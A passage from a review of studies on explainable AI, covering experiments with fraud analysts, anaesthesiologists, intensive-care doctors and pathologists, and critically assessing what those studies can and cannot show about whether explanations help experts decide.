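A background in AI can also make people too trusting. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an AI background. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only described its actions in ordinary language, and one displayed the numbers that determined its actions.

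Those numbers came from Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. The program then takes the action with the highest value:

chosen action = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is a possible action. In a hypothetical case, the robot displays 4.1 for "wait" and 2.7 for "go forward". An observer can tell from these numbers that the robot will wait and that waiting scored higher, but not that a boulder makes waiting sensible.

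Both groups still over-trusted the numbers, for different reasons, and people with an AI background were more inclined to do so. Because the values determine the robot's action, a table of them is in one sense direct access to its decision, and it may look that way to a machine-learning expert. But high fidelity doesn't make the numbers meaningful.

This seems to conflict with the scepticism of the Titanic experts, but the groups were different. Naqvi and colleagues' novices, most of whom had a master's degree, would probably have counted as having an AI background in the robot study. Some training may make numbers more persuasive, and further practice may lead people to question them. Neither study tested this, and their tasks were very different.

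The robot study measured participants' perceptions, such as how intelligent and understandable they found the robots. Every robot reached its goal, so nobody had to rely on the numbers to catch an error, and the results can't show how often misplaced faith would lead to a bad decision.

### One tool or several

Separate tools for data scientists and domain experts might make sense if the two groups need different information. In *XAutoML* (2022), Zöller, Titov and colleagues asked 36 people what they would want to know before trusting automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds and compares many models with little human help. About 16 described themselves as data scientists, 11 as domain experts and nine as AutoML researchers.

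Participants ranked 24 cards that each named a piece of information, such as statistics about the data or a simple imitation of the model. Almost everyone ranked the model's performance first, and explanations of its behaviour generally came next. The groups differed significantly on eight cards. Domain experts cared more about what the columns in the data meant, while AutoML researchers cared more about how the software had searched for a model.

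Most of these differences are between the AutoML researchers and everyone else. According to the paper's text, domain experts were less interested than both other groups in the steps and settings of a model, but in its table of significant differences, domain experts and data scientists differ on only one card, the meaning of the columns. With 24 cards and a 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such difference unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. This difference is plausible, though, because data scientists said they would always explore the data before using AutoML. The rankings support a separate view for tool developers more than they support separate views for domain experts and data scientists.

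The groups also overlapped. 55% of participants had expertise in at least two of three areas: the domain, machine learning and AutoML. Zöller and colleagues therefore built one tool, XAutoML, which contains everything and lets users hide what they don't need. They argue that separate tools would force people to switch between them, and that preferences vary even within a group.

The same 36 people tried XAutoML after seeing a standard notebook. On a five-point scale, agreement that they had enough information to decide whether to use the model rose from 2.37 to 4.21 among domain experts and from 2.54 to 4.35 among data scientists. Agreement that they had an idea of what the software had done rose much less among domain experts (from 2.84 to 3.37) than among data scientists (from 2.88 to 4.19). But using XAutoML second, in an interview with one of its creators, could have raised the ratings,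 as could recruitment that started with the creators' colleagues and contacts.

In the first set of ratings, people with less skill in machine learning tended to claim a better understanding of what the model did, but when asked to explain it, they repeated what it was supposed to predict. This suggests that self-reported measures can be unreliable. Once they had XAutoML, most domain experts quickly rejected the model that the software had recommended, based on its performance figures and a simple model that approximated it.

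An AutoML researcher replaying a search in XAutoML noticed that the search had suddenly begun to favour very short sequences of steps, when it was supposed to build longer and longer ones. The cause was a bug in the code. The log file contained the same information, but XAutoML made the problem visible in under two minutes. This is only one case, but the bug was a real one that nobody had planted, and the display that exposed it would have meant little to most domain experts.

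Having everything in one place overwhelmed participants from different backgrounds at first, and they usually needed about 40 minutes to adjust. That may be acceptable for someone who builds models every week, but a doctor with a few minutes for each patient is unlikely to persist. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model choose and translate the explanations for each type of user. Users would not have to search through panels, but they would depend on the language model to select the right information and describe it faithfully.

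Participants gave XAutoML's simpler remedy, the option to hide information, a lukewarm 3.71 out of 5. People with only one kind of expertise saw its benefit, others were indifferent, and a few disliked it because they wanted to look through everything.

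## Tests of general-purpose explanations on professional tasks

People needed about 40 minutes to get used to XAutoML. A fraud analyst spends about a minute deciding whether to approve an online payment, so an explanation has to help almost immediately. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether general-purpose explanations help that quickly.

### Two experiments with the same analysts

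The analysts reviewed payments to a large online retailer, whose model gives each one a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments below 500, rejects those above 617, and sends the rest to an analyst. Analysts therefore mostly see payments with inconclusive scores.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first gave the analysts only the payment details, then added the score, and finally added an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of many decision trees. Each explanation listed six features in ordinary words, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it.

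The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with only the details, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The only significant difference in accuracy was the drop when analysts first saw the score (p = 0.08, threshold 0.10).

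Half the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the analysts' real work. Analysts who expect mostly genuine payments tend to approve them, which lowers their accuracy much more when half are fraudulent. For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate of fraud and 500 payments in every condition, instead of 200 or 300. They also let analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

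Changing the fraud rate alone would change the first study's ranking. The middle column below shows the study's accuracy figures recalculated for 15% fraud, assuming analysts would still have caught the same share of frauds and wrongly blocked the same share of genuine payments.

| What analysts saw | First study, 50% fraud | First study, recalculated for 15% | Second study, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
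| Payment details | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After the recalculation, the payment details alone no longer give the best accuracy, and the two studies have nearly the same result for that condition. Their results differ most for the score, which Jesus and colleagues tested on only 200 payments. The apparent benefit of explanations may therefore be due largely to an unusually poor result in the comparison group.

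### What each mistake costs

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from a blocked customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = 1 − (revenue from the analysts' decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions)

To get the revenue, they multiplied the value of each payment by a weight that depends on the decision.

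| Decision | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a genuine payment | 4 | The sale (1) plus the customer's expected future purchases (3) |
| Block a genuine payment | 3.2 | A 50% chance of keeping the sale (0.5) plus a 90% chance of keeping the future purchases (2.7) |
| Block a fraud | 0 | No revenue gained or lost |
| Approve a fraud | −3 | The refund, the lost goods, card charges and the risk of attracting more fraud |

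Suppose an analyst reviews three genuine payments and one fraudulent payment of $100 each. Perfect decisions are worth 3 × $400 = $1,200. Blocking one genuine customer reduces this to $1,120, a regret of 6.7%. Approving the fraudulent payment instead reduces it to $900, a regret of 25%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases because the analyst is right about three of the four payments.

(The published formula adds the weight for a missed fraud to the losses. Since that weight is −3, missing a fraud would reduce the regret. The formula only makes sense if the weight counts as a cost of 3.)

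With these weights, blocking a payment is the better choice once the chance of fraud is above about 21%. The weights also make accuracy a poor target. Someone who approved every payment without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if frauds and genuine payments had the same average value, that person's regret would be about 13%, higher than the analysts' in any condition.

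Some of the weights are guesses. Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays with another card, so they assumed a 50% chance. They also settled the values after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts. But they tried a wide range of values and found no significant difference in regret with any of them, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

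### More time and more confidence

The full results of the second experiment also include two kinds of sham explanation. One listed random features, and the other used facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 s |
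| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 s |

The score made analysts faster without significantly changing regret. None of the three explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate over the score alone. SHAP added about 16 seconds per payment (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter about 14 (p = 0.03). LIME added six seconds, which was not a significant increase.

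Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the analysts' time for each escalation, to allow for the senior analyst's work. If the averages include this penalty in full, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score would come from fewer escalations. Six of the 16 seconds added with SHAP would come from slightly more escalations, and the other ten from the time analysts themselves spent on the payment.

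The ten-minute penalty for each escalation also matters for the sham explanations. The analysts took less time with random features than with SHAP, and the researchers suggest that the analysts had learned by then to ignore explanations. But the difference in the number of escalations is large enough for the penalty to explain the whole gap in time.

Explanations made the analysts more confident. They chose the top confidence rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of payments with only the details, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, though the difference was not significant. Practice could explain some of the rise in confidence, since it grew as the experiment went on, but not all of it, because the sham explanations came last and confidence fell to about the level for the score alone.

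The analysts also rated their information as much poorer with sham explanations than with no explanation, even though they still had the payment details. They could evidently recognise a bad explanation, but this did not help them make better decisions, since their regret was about the same with good explanations as with bad ones.

This experiment is better evidence about speed than about correct decisions. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments include only about 75 frauds. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points in the share of frauds caught. That share was about ten points lower with each of the three explanations than with the score alone, which could be chance or a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

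### Whether a specialist tool would have worked

Amarasinghe and colleagues call for explanations designed for specific uses but tested none. They also acknowledge that feature attributions of any kind may work poorly for these transactions, because the model is uncertain about them.

The researchers suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score gives them no new information. If so, any explanation of the score may have little to add, even one written in fraud analysts' own language. The three methods already used readable descriptions of the features, and rewording these would not make the score more informative.

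The analysts wanted different information, such as how the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been before. One suggested putting all the important details in one window to avoid scrolling. These requests favor building a tool specifically for fraud review, but much of its value might come from case history and layout rather than from better explanations of the model.

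The three analysts also used the explanations differently. One ignored them when they didn't make sense, and reported being much faster that way. Another checked them carefully and expected to speed up after coming to trust them. The delays remained after the researchers controlled for differences between the analysts. But the retailer had only these three analysts to test, so even precise measurements from 500 payments per condition can't show how another analyst would behave.

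Because the conditions ran in sequence, practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons. Practice normally makes people faster, so it doesn't explain why the analysts slowed down when they received explanations, and it could have hidden part of the delay. Unlike at work, the analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes, which might have helped them learn when an explanation was worth reading.

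#### Why LIME may have added so little

General-purpose methods can explain the same score quite differently. In the first study, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their features in common, or between one and two of the six on each list. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45.3%.

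When an explanation gives the same reason for nearly every payment, an analyst can read it quickly but learns little about the payment at hand. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared the explanations with the features that analysts value. On fraudulent payments, the average alignment scores were 2.05 for LIME, 2.15 for SHAP and 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

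In the same study, analysts gave all features similar importance when they detected no fraud. Reducing a genuine payment to six features may therefore seem unnatural to an expert. This fits the argument that simple explanations deprive experts of useful information, but the analysts could always see the full details on the same screen, so the experiments did not directly test the effect of losing them.

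#### A task-specific method that did help

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises a study of matching papers to reviewers that gives more direct support. At an academic conference, a model shortlists possible reviewers for each submitted paper, and a person called a meta-reviewer chooses among them. The researchers worked with an expert on peer review to design a simpler substitute for this task. Participants had to find the article that best matched a summary, with help from highlighted text.

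General-purpose methods made people more confident but led to significantly worse decisions than the model's score alone. Most participants who saw the methods' highlights still thought they were useful. In one example, SHAP did not visibly highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the correct article from the others.

The researchers' own method, which looks for similar sentences and phrases in the two documents, highlighted it along with the other key parts. People did better with this method than with either the general-purpose explanations or the score alone. The fraud experiments did not include this comparison. But the method points out evidence in the documents whether or not the model used it, so it can help someone choose a reviewer but doesn't explain why the model made its shortlist.

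The participants were not real meta-reviewers, and the people who designed the task also built the winning method. The result supports building tools around a task, but it is weak evidence that explanations in specialist terms help specialists.

### Tests with doctors

Medical studies have often reported better results with explainable AI, but many don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) tested a system called Prescience with five anaesthesiologists. Prescience estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low.

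The display used a feature attribution, but the researchers adapted it to the operating room. In one example, the odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times the usual level. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a small volume of air per breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75, and all other factors combined by 1.2. The doctor can't change the patient's weight during surgery but may be able to change how much air the patient gets.

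The anaesthesiologists rated the risk of low oxygen in recordings of past operations, sometimes with Prescience and sometimes without. The researchers scored these ratings by AUC, the chance that an anaesthesiologist rated a random case that led to low oxygen as riskier than a random case that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
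|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes of surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a lot, but they never saw the model's risk estimate without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed. A doctor who just copied the model's estimate would have scored 0.83 before surgery, higher than the doctors who had both the estimate and the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. There is no sign that the explanation helped them judge when to disagree with the model, as a good one might have.

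The cases also included low oxygen unusually often, in about half of the operations and a third of the moments chosen during surgery. Even so, the researchers used the results to estimate that doctors could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. That estimate assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would perform as well in real operations as they did with recordings. Nine years later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP is the dominant explanation method in the field but that hospitals have largely not adopted the prediction models.

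#### Explanations of a biased model

A larger study tested whether explanations help when the model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians to judge the cause of sudden breathing failure in short case descriptions. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 457 clinicians took part and chose between pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, then saw three normal predictions and three from a deliberately biased model.

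Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% from the unaided level when normal AI predictions were accompanied by image-based explanations. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, reports that biased predictions reduced accuracy by 11.3% and that explanations did not prevent this drop.

The explanations contained enough information to expose the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know enough medicine to see that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Faithful explanations and subject knowledge were therefore not enough for clinicians to catch the problem, perhaps because they took a highlighted area as a place to look instead of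 a reason to doubt the model.

This goes against the hope that experts will use their knowledge to check an explanation, as the doctor does with the flu prediction in Ribeiro and colleagues' example. A specialist explanation might state in words that the model relied on bone density, which would be harder to miss. Jabbour and colleagues' results can't show whether clinicians would then reject the prediction.

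#### Prescriptions without a correct answer

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) included the condition that Lundberg and colleagues lacked. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases, and each case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or that AI suggestion plus a simple display of which features mattered.

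The AI's suggestion alone changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no advice, and the suggestion with an explanation changed it by 85. For the vasopressor, both versions had the same average effect. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so the explanation did not noticeably slow them down, unlike in the fraud experiment.

Doctors disagree about the best doses for sepsis, so the researchers measured influence on doctors' decisions rather than the accuracy of those decisions. The explanation hardly changed what doctors did, but the experiment can't show whether it should have. If the AI's suggestion was bad, for example, an explanation that made doctors less willing to follow it would be valuable.

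Several doctors said the highlighted features seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues argue that an AI may find real patterns that doctors don't recognise, and that an honest explanation of those patterns is unlikely to persuade them. Rewriting the explanation in familiar medical terms might make it more persuasive but less faithful to the model.

Years in practice accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how closely doctors followed the suggested doses. This provides no evidence in favor of giving junior and senior doctors separate displays. However, all the participants were intensive-care doctors, and even the juniors knew far more about sepsis than the public.

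#### Images, where heatmaps might do better

Explanations may be more useful when users can check them visually. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test of this with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. The neurosurgeons also completed the conditions in sequence, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

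Heatmaps may be more useful for factory inspection. According to the circuit-board text in Truss and colleagues' experiment, they made inspectors more accurate. This would be a benefit of the heatmaps themselves if the inspectors without them already had the AI's prediction. An inspector can often see whether a part is damaged by looking at a highlighted patch, whereas a fraud analyst can't see fraud in a highlighted delivery address. This suggests that a simple general-purpose tool could serve experts well if the evidence is visible and they can judge it quickly.

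*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports another favourable result, but like the X-ray experiment with arrows, the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

### How easier tests can favour simple tools

In a common proxy task, people use an explanation to predict the model's output. Suppose the explanation of a payment's fraud score has four long red bars and two short green ones. Someone who knows nothing about fraud can guess that the score is high by comparing the colours. A simple chart should therefore do very well on this test, especially with lay users.

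Fraud analysts rarely need to predict the model's score, since it is already on their screen. They need to know whether the payment is fraudulent, and the model may be wrong about that. A chart that makes the score easy to predict could therefore do best on the proxy test without helping the analyst. A display of the customer's history might help the analyst spot a fraud but do poorly on the test, because it does not make the score easier to predict.

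Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment on this problem from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues. How well people predicted the model's output with an explanation did not indicate how well the explanation would help them make an actual decision, and neither did their ratings of the explanations.

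Self-reported measures can favour accessible tools because people may rate an explanation highly for being easy to read. The fraud analysts became more confident, but their decisions didn't improve, and participants in the reviewer-matching study liked highlights that made their choices worse. Among the intensive-care doctors, ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed explained advice. This last result is weaker evidence about whether the explanations were useful, because doctors can follow advice without benefiting from it.

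Users' ratings sometimes match their measured performance. In the first fraud study, the analysts thought LIME did less to speed them up than the other two methods, and they were slower with it, taking 50 seconds per payment compared with 43 with TreeInterpreter and 46 with SHAP. People may notice delays more easily than mistakes, particularly when nobody tells them which decisions were wrong.

Even a rigorous study's results may not apply to the intended use if the participants or outcomes differ. The most rigorous study in the imaging review, according to the review itself, randomly assigned 118 people to three types of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer, scored higher than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, so a hospital couldn't assume that radiologists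 would prefer the same explanation or make better diagnoses with it.

### Why realistic tests are small

The three fraud analysts had to fit both experiments around their normal work. The second alone required 3,500 reviews, which would take about 45 to 60 hours at the recorded speeds. Jesus and colleagues limited the first two stages of their study to 200 payments each because the analysts had little time and the business needed them for other work.

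Realistic tests need even larger samples because serious mistakes are usually uncommon. A set of 300 reviews includes 150 frauds if half the payments are fraudulent, but only 45 at the real rate of 15%. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of frauds caught, researchers would need about 300 frauds, and therefore 2,000 payments, in each condition (assuming 80% power and the studies' significance threshold of 0.10). Seven conditions would require 14,000 reviews, and the results still might not apply to other analysts.

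Researchers also need tasks where the right answer is known and a bad decision harms no one. Old payments and recorded operations meet both requirements, but people can behave differently when their decisions have no consequences. One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than real work, and some of the analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on the job. The experimental setting may therefore account for part of the measured delay.

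Chen and Talwalkar propose screening explanations with simulated users before testing them with professionals. For the fraud task, researchers would train a machine-learning model on the information an analyst would see, including the explanation, and measure how well the model predicts fraud. If adding an explanation doesn't improve the predictions, the explanation probably contains little useful information, and the researchers can have analysts test a more promising one instead.

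A trial of this method with the fraud data agreed with the analysts' negative results. The method would have cost far less than 3,500 expert reviews, and it could compare many more designs, including specialist ones. But a simulated user has no trouble reading a crowded screen and doesn't become overconfident, so a tool that passed the simulation could still slow analysts down, as SHAP and TreeInterpreter did.

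## Design studies of tools built for one profession

The fraud analysts saw general-purpose explanations with readable labels, but they wanted past cases and a better layout. Designers of domain-specific tools start from requests like these. They watch members of one profession at work, build a prototype based on what they observe, and ask a few professionals to try it.

Tailoring can change a tool's wording, how it groups the evidence, when it shows results during the working day and which question it answers. For the heart-failure model, a designer could replace a raw potassium value with "potassium above the normal limit", group potassium and creatinine under "kidney function", and show the result when the cardiologist opens the morning's patient list. The designer could also make the tool answer "Which patient should I call first?" instead of "Why is the score 83%?"

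New wording leaves the numbers unchanged, but grouping adds them together, which can hide opposing effects. If creatinine adds 12 points to a patient's risk and potassium subtracts 9 (invented figures), a single bar for kidney function shows +3, and the cardiologist may conclude that the kidneys hardly mattered. Changing the question departs most from the model, because a useful answer may draw on facts the model never used. In that case the display helps with the decision without explaining the model, like the highlights that helped people match papers to reviewers.

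### How xPath follows a pathologist's work

*Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool built for pathologists who grade meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. The grade, from 1 to 3, affects treatment. Surgery or radiation alone can be enough for grade 1, while grades 2 and 3 often need both.

The team first watched four pathologists, with between 9 and 44 years of experience, examine a case while thinking aloud. One patient's tissue often fills more than ten slides, and searching them for dividing cells (mitoses) can take hours. The official guidelines are also vague on some points, such as how large a nucleolus (a structure inside the cell nucleus) must be to count as "prominent". Pathologists sometimes have trainees mark the important areas and then check what the trainees found, so the researchers designed the AI to mark areas for the pathologist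 to check in the same way.

xPath works as follows:

1. The software cuts the scanned slides into small tiles. Six AI models and two simpler rules search the tiles for eight criteria from the World Health Organization's guidelines, including mitoses, dead tissue and invasion of the brain.
2. It combines the findings according to the guidelines. For example, 4 to 19 mitoses in ten adjacent microscope fields mean grade 2, and 20 or more mean grade 3.
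3. The first screen shows the suggested grade and all eight criteria, with an arrow at the criterion that decided the grade.
4. Clicking on a criterion opens a list of image samples. Each sample for mitosis comes with a probability, a confidence level and a heatmap.
5. Clicking on a sample shows where it lies on the whole slide, so the pathologist can zoom in and look at the surrounding tissue.
6. The pathologist approves the sample, rejects it or marks it as uncertain, and xPath updates the suggested grade.

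The upper levels of xPath's explanation have very high fidelity because the software computes the grade from the criteria shown on the screen. These levels are domain-specific, and they meet the condition for a good specialist explanation because they use the expert's own concepts. At the lowest level, a neural network classifies cells as dividing or not, and the only explanation of its classifications is a heatmap from a variant of Grad-CAM, a general-purpose method.

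Errors in detecting mitoses can change the grade. On test images, the mitosis model had an F1 score of 0.755, a measure that combines the share of real mitoses the model finds with the share of its detections that are real. Suppose both shares are about 75% and an area contains 20 mitoses. The model finds 15 and wrongly marks 5 other cells, so its total of 20 gives the correct grade, 3. A pathologist who rejects the five false detections but doesn't search for the five missed mitoses will lower the count to 15 and the grade to 2.

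### What the xPath evaluation can show

Twelve pathology professionals from three medical centres tried xPath in online sessions of about 70 minutes. Nine were fellows or senior residents, two were attending physicians and one was a junior resident. Each graded one case with an ordinary slide viewer and one to four other cases with xPath.

| Measure | Ordinary viewer | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 7 of 12 | 17 of 20 |
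| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |
| Fit with existing workflow (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 5.91 |
| Would use it if regulators approved it (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 6.42 |

The viewer had no AI, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the AI's detections from the benefit of arranging them by the pathologists' criteria. A plain list of suspicious areas might have raised accuracy just as much. The difference in accuracy is also uncertain, because a gap at least this large would arise about 12% of the time if the two systems were equally good. That calculation doesn't account for some people grading several cases with xPath. Faster participants also contributed more of the xPath cases.

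All three wrong grades with xPath were too low. Gu and colleagues attribute them to over-reliance, because participants concentrated on the evidence xPath had found and missed features it had overlooked. One participant admitted to getting caught up in the boxes and forgetting to look at the whole case. Tracing a grade back to its evidence helps a pathologist catch false detections but not features the AI missed, since those have no box to click.

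xPath was probably slower because participants kept their normal routine and checked the AI's findings as well. Even so, they reported less effort. Their average effort rating for xPath appears as 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, so there must be an error in either the figure or the description of the scale. The rating for comprehensiveness has another problem. The questionnaire defined a comprehensive system as one that detects several criteria over the entire slide, and a viewer without AI detects nothing.

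The most useful ratings compare the parts of xPath. Participants rated the analysis of multiple criteria 6.50 out of 7 for helpfulness, the list of evidence 6.00, the heatmap 5.17, the confidence level 3.92 and the probability 3.83. Pathologists evidently preferred the parts that matched their own work to the standard AI displays, although some of the gap comes from print that was too small to read comfortably.

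Some participants found the heatmap confusing, especially when the colour was scattered, but one used it to work out that the AI was probably mistaking neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, for dividing cells. With only the list of samples, the participant could have seen that the AI was wrong but not the likely reason.

All twelve participants preferred xPath to the digital viewer. However, seven said they would rather use a microscope and glass slides than a digital viewer, and the researchers did not compare xPath with a microscope. The high rating for future use may therefore be weak evidence that laboratories still using glass slides would adopt xPath.

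### The explainability paradox

xPath's designers chose the explanations before pathologists rated them. Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, instead showed pathologists samples of several kinds and combined a questionnaire with interviews. The samples explained an AI that labels cells as positive or negative for Ki-67, a marker of cell growth.

Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a record of the study's public code, lists seven samples:

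- a heatmap for one selected cell, and another for a whole region
- a chart of the features that counted most towards a positive label
- typical examples of positive and negative cells
- two displays of how a cell would have to change for the AI to label it differently
- a display that flagged the AI's least confident labels for review

Gu and colleagues report that pathologists preferred simple visual explanations, which were closer to how they already examine slides. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appears to describe the same study and adds that participants worried about how many interpretations a simple explanation allows.

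The explanations pathologists find easiest to take in may also be the easiest to misread. Anyone can see a red patch on a group of cells without training, but it doesn't show whether the AI responded to the cells' shape, their colour or a flaw in the slide. Pathologists have to infer the reason themselves, and they will probably choose one that fits the diagnosis they have in mind. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a review co-authored by Evans, warn that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias in this way. They add that different techniques often produce different heatmaps for the same image, and that few pathologists know which technique they are looking at.

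The study doesn't establish whether pathologists correctly understood the explanations they found easy. After each sample, they rated on a questionnaire how intelligible, informative and valuable it was. Testing their understanding would have required questions with right answers, such as which of two cells the AI would label positive, or whether a given heatmap came from a faulty model. Misreading is therefore a reasonable concern, but the ratings can't confirm it. The concern has some support from the earlier experiment, in which most people could find the longest bar on a chart but couldn't say what its length meant.

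In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners reviewed chest X-rays with AI explanations presented as heatmaps, text or both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Text is less ambiguous than a heatmap, but it can be more convincing when it is wrong.

Explanations based on specialist concepts can also be hard to interpret. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* began with the assumption that scores for human concepts would be more intuitive than heatmaps. The researchers found some of their bar charts unintuitive from a clinical point of view, even though the charts contained all the information needed to detect a bias in the model. The method's earlier successes used concepts anyone can understand, such as "striped" and "red", whereas pathology concepts require specialist knowledge.

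Plass and colleagues recommend an interface where the pathologist can ask "why" and "what if", which could settle some ambiguities. For instance, if the AI keeps its label when the pathologist changes a cell's colour but not its shape, colour probably didn't matter much. But asking questions would take longer than glancing at a heatmap, and pathologists would have to think of the right ones.

### What clinicians prefer

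Three recent studies asked hospital clinicians about explanations for predictions from patient records. All three used general-purpose methods, so the results can show what clinicians want from a tailored tool but not whether they would do better with one.

In the hospitalisation study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians in Pavia reviewed AI predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be hospitalised. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each saw ten cases, with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from the AraucanaXAI method, and a Bayesian network, which was a separate model that served as its own explanation.

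Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic centres about explanations of a model that predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants compared a feature attribution, a rule ("if these conditions hold, the risk is high") and a counterfactual (changes to the patient's measurements that would lower the predicted risk).

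In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. For each of two patients, two methods gave different reasons for the same alert.

| Study | Participants | Result | Wrong predictions included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* | 10 | SHAP first, decision tree second, Bayesian network last | Yes, half the cases |
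| Brown and colleagues | 39 | Feature attribution first, the other two close together | No, all five patients were high-risk |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 | No ranking, and little concern about conflicting reasons | No |

#### Rankings that depend on the specialty

In Pavia, infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP, the simplest chart, as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their judgements. Emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use.

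With five doctors in each group, one person's preference could account for much of the difference. The two participants who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each tree. This suggests the SHAP charts were quicker to read, but not that they led to better judgements.

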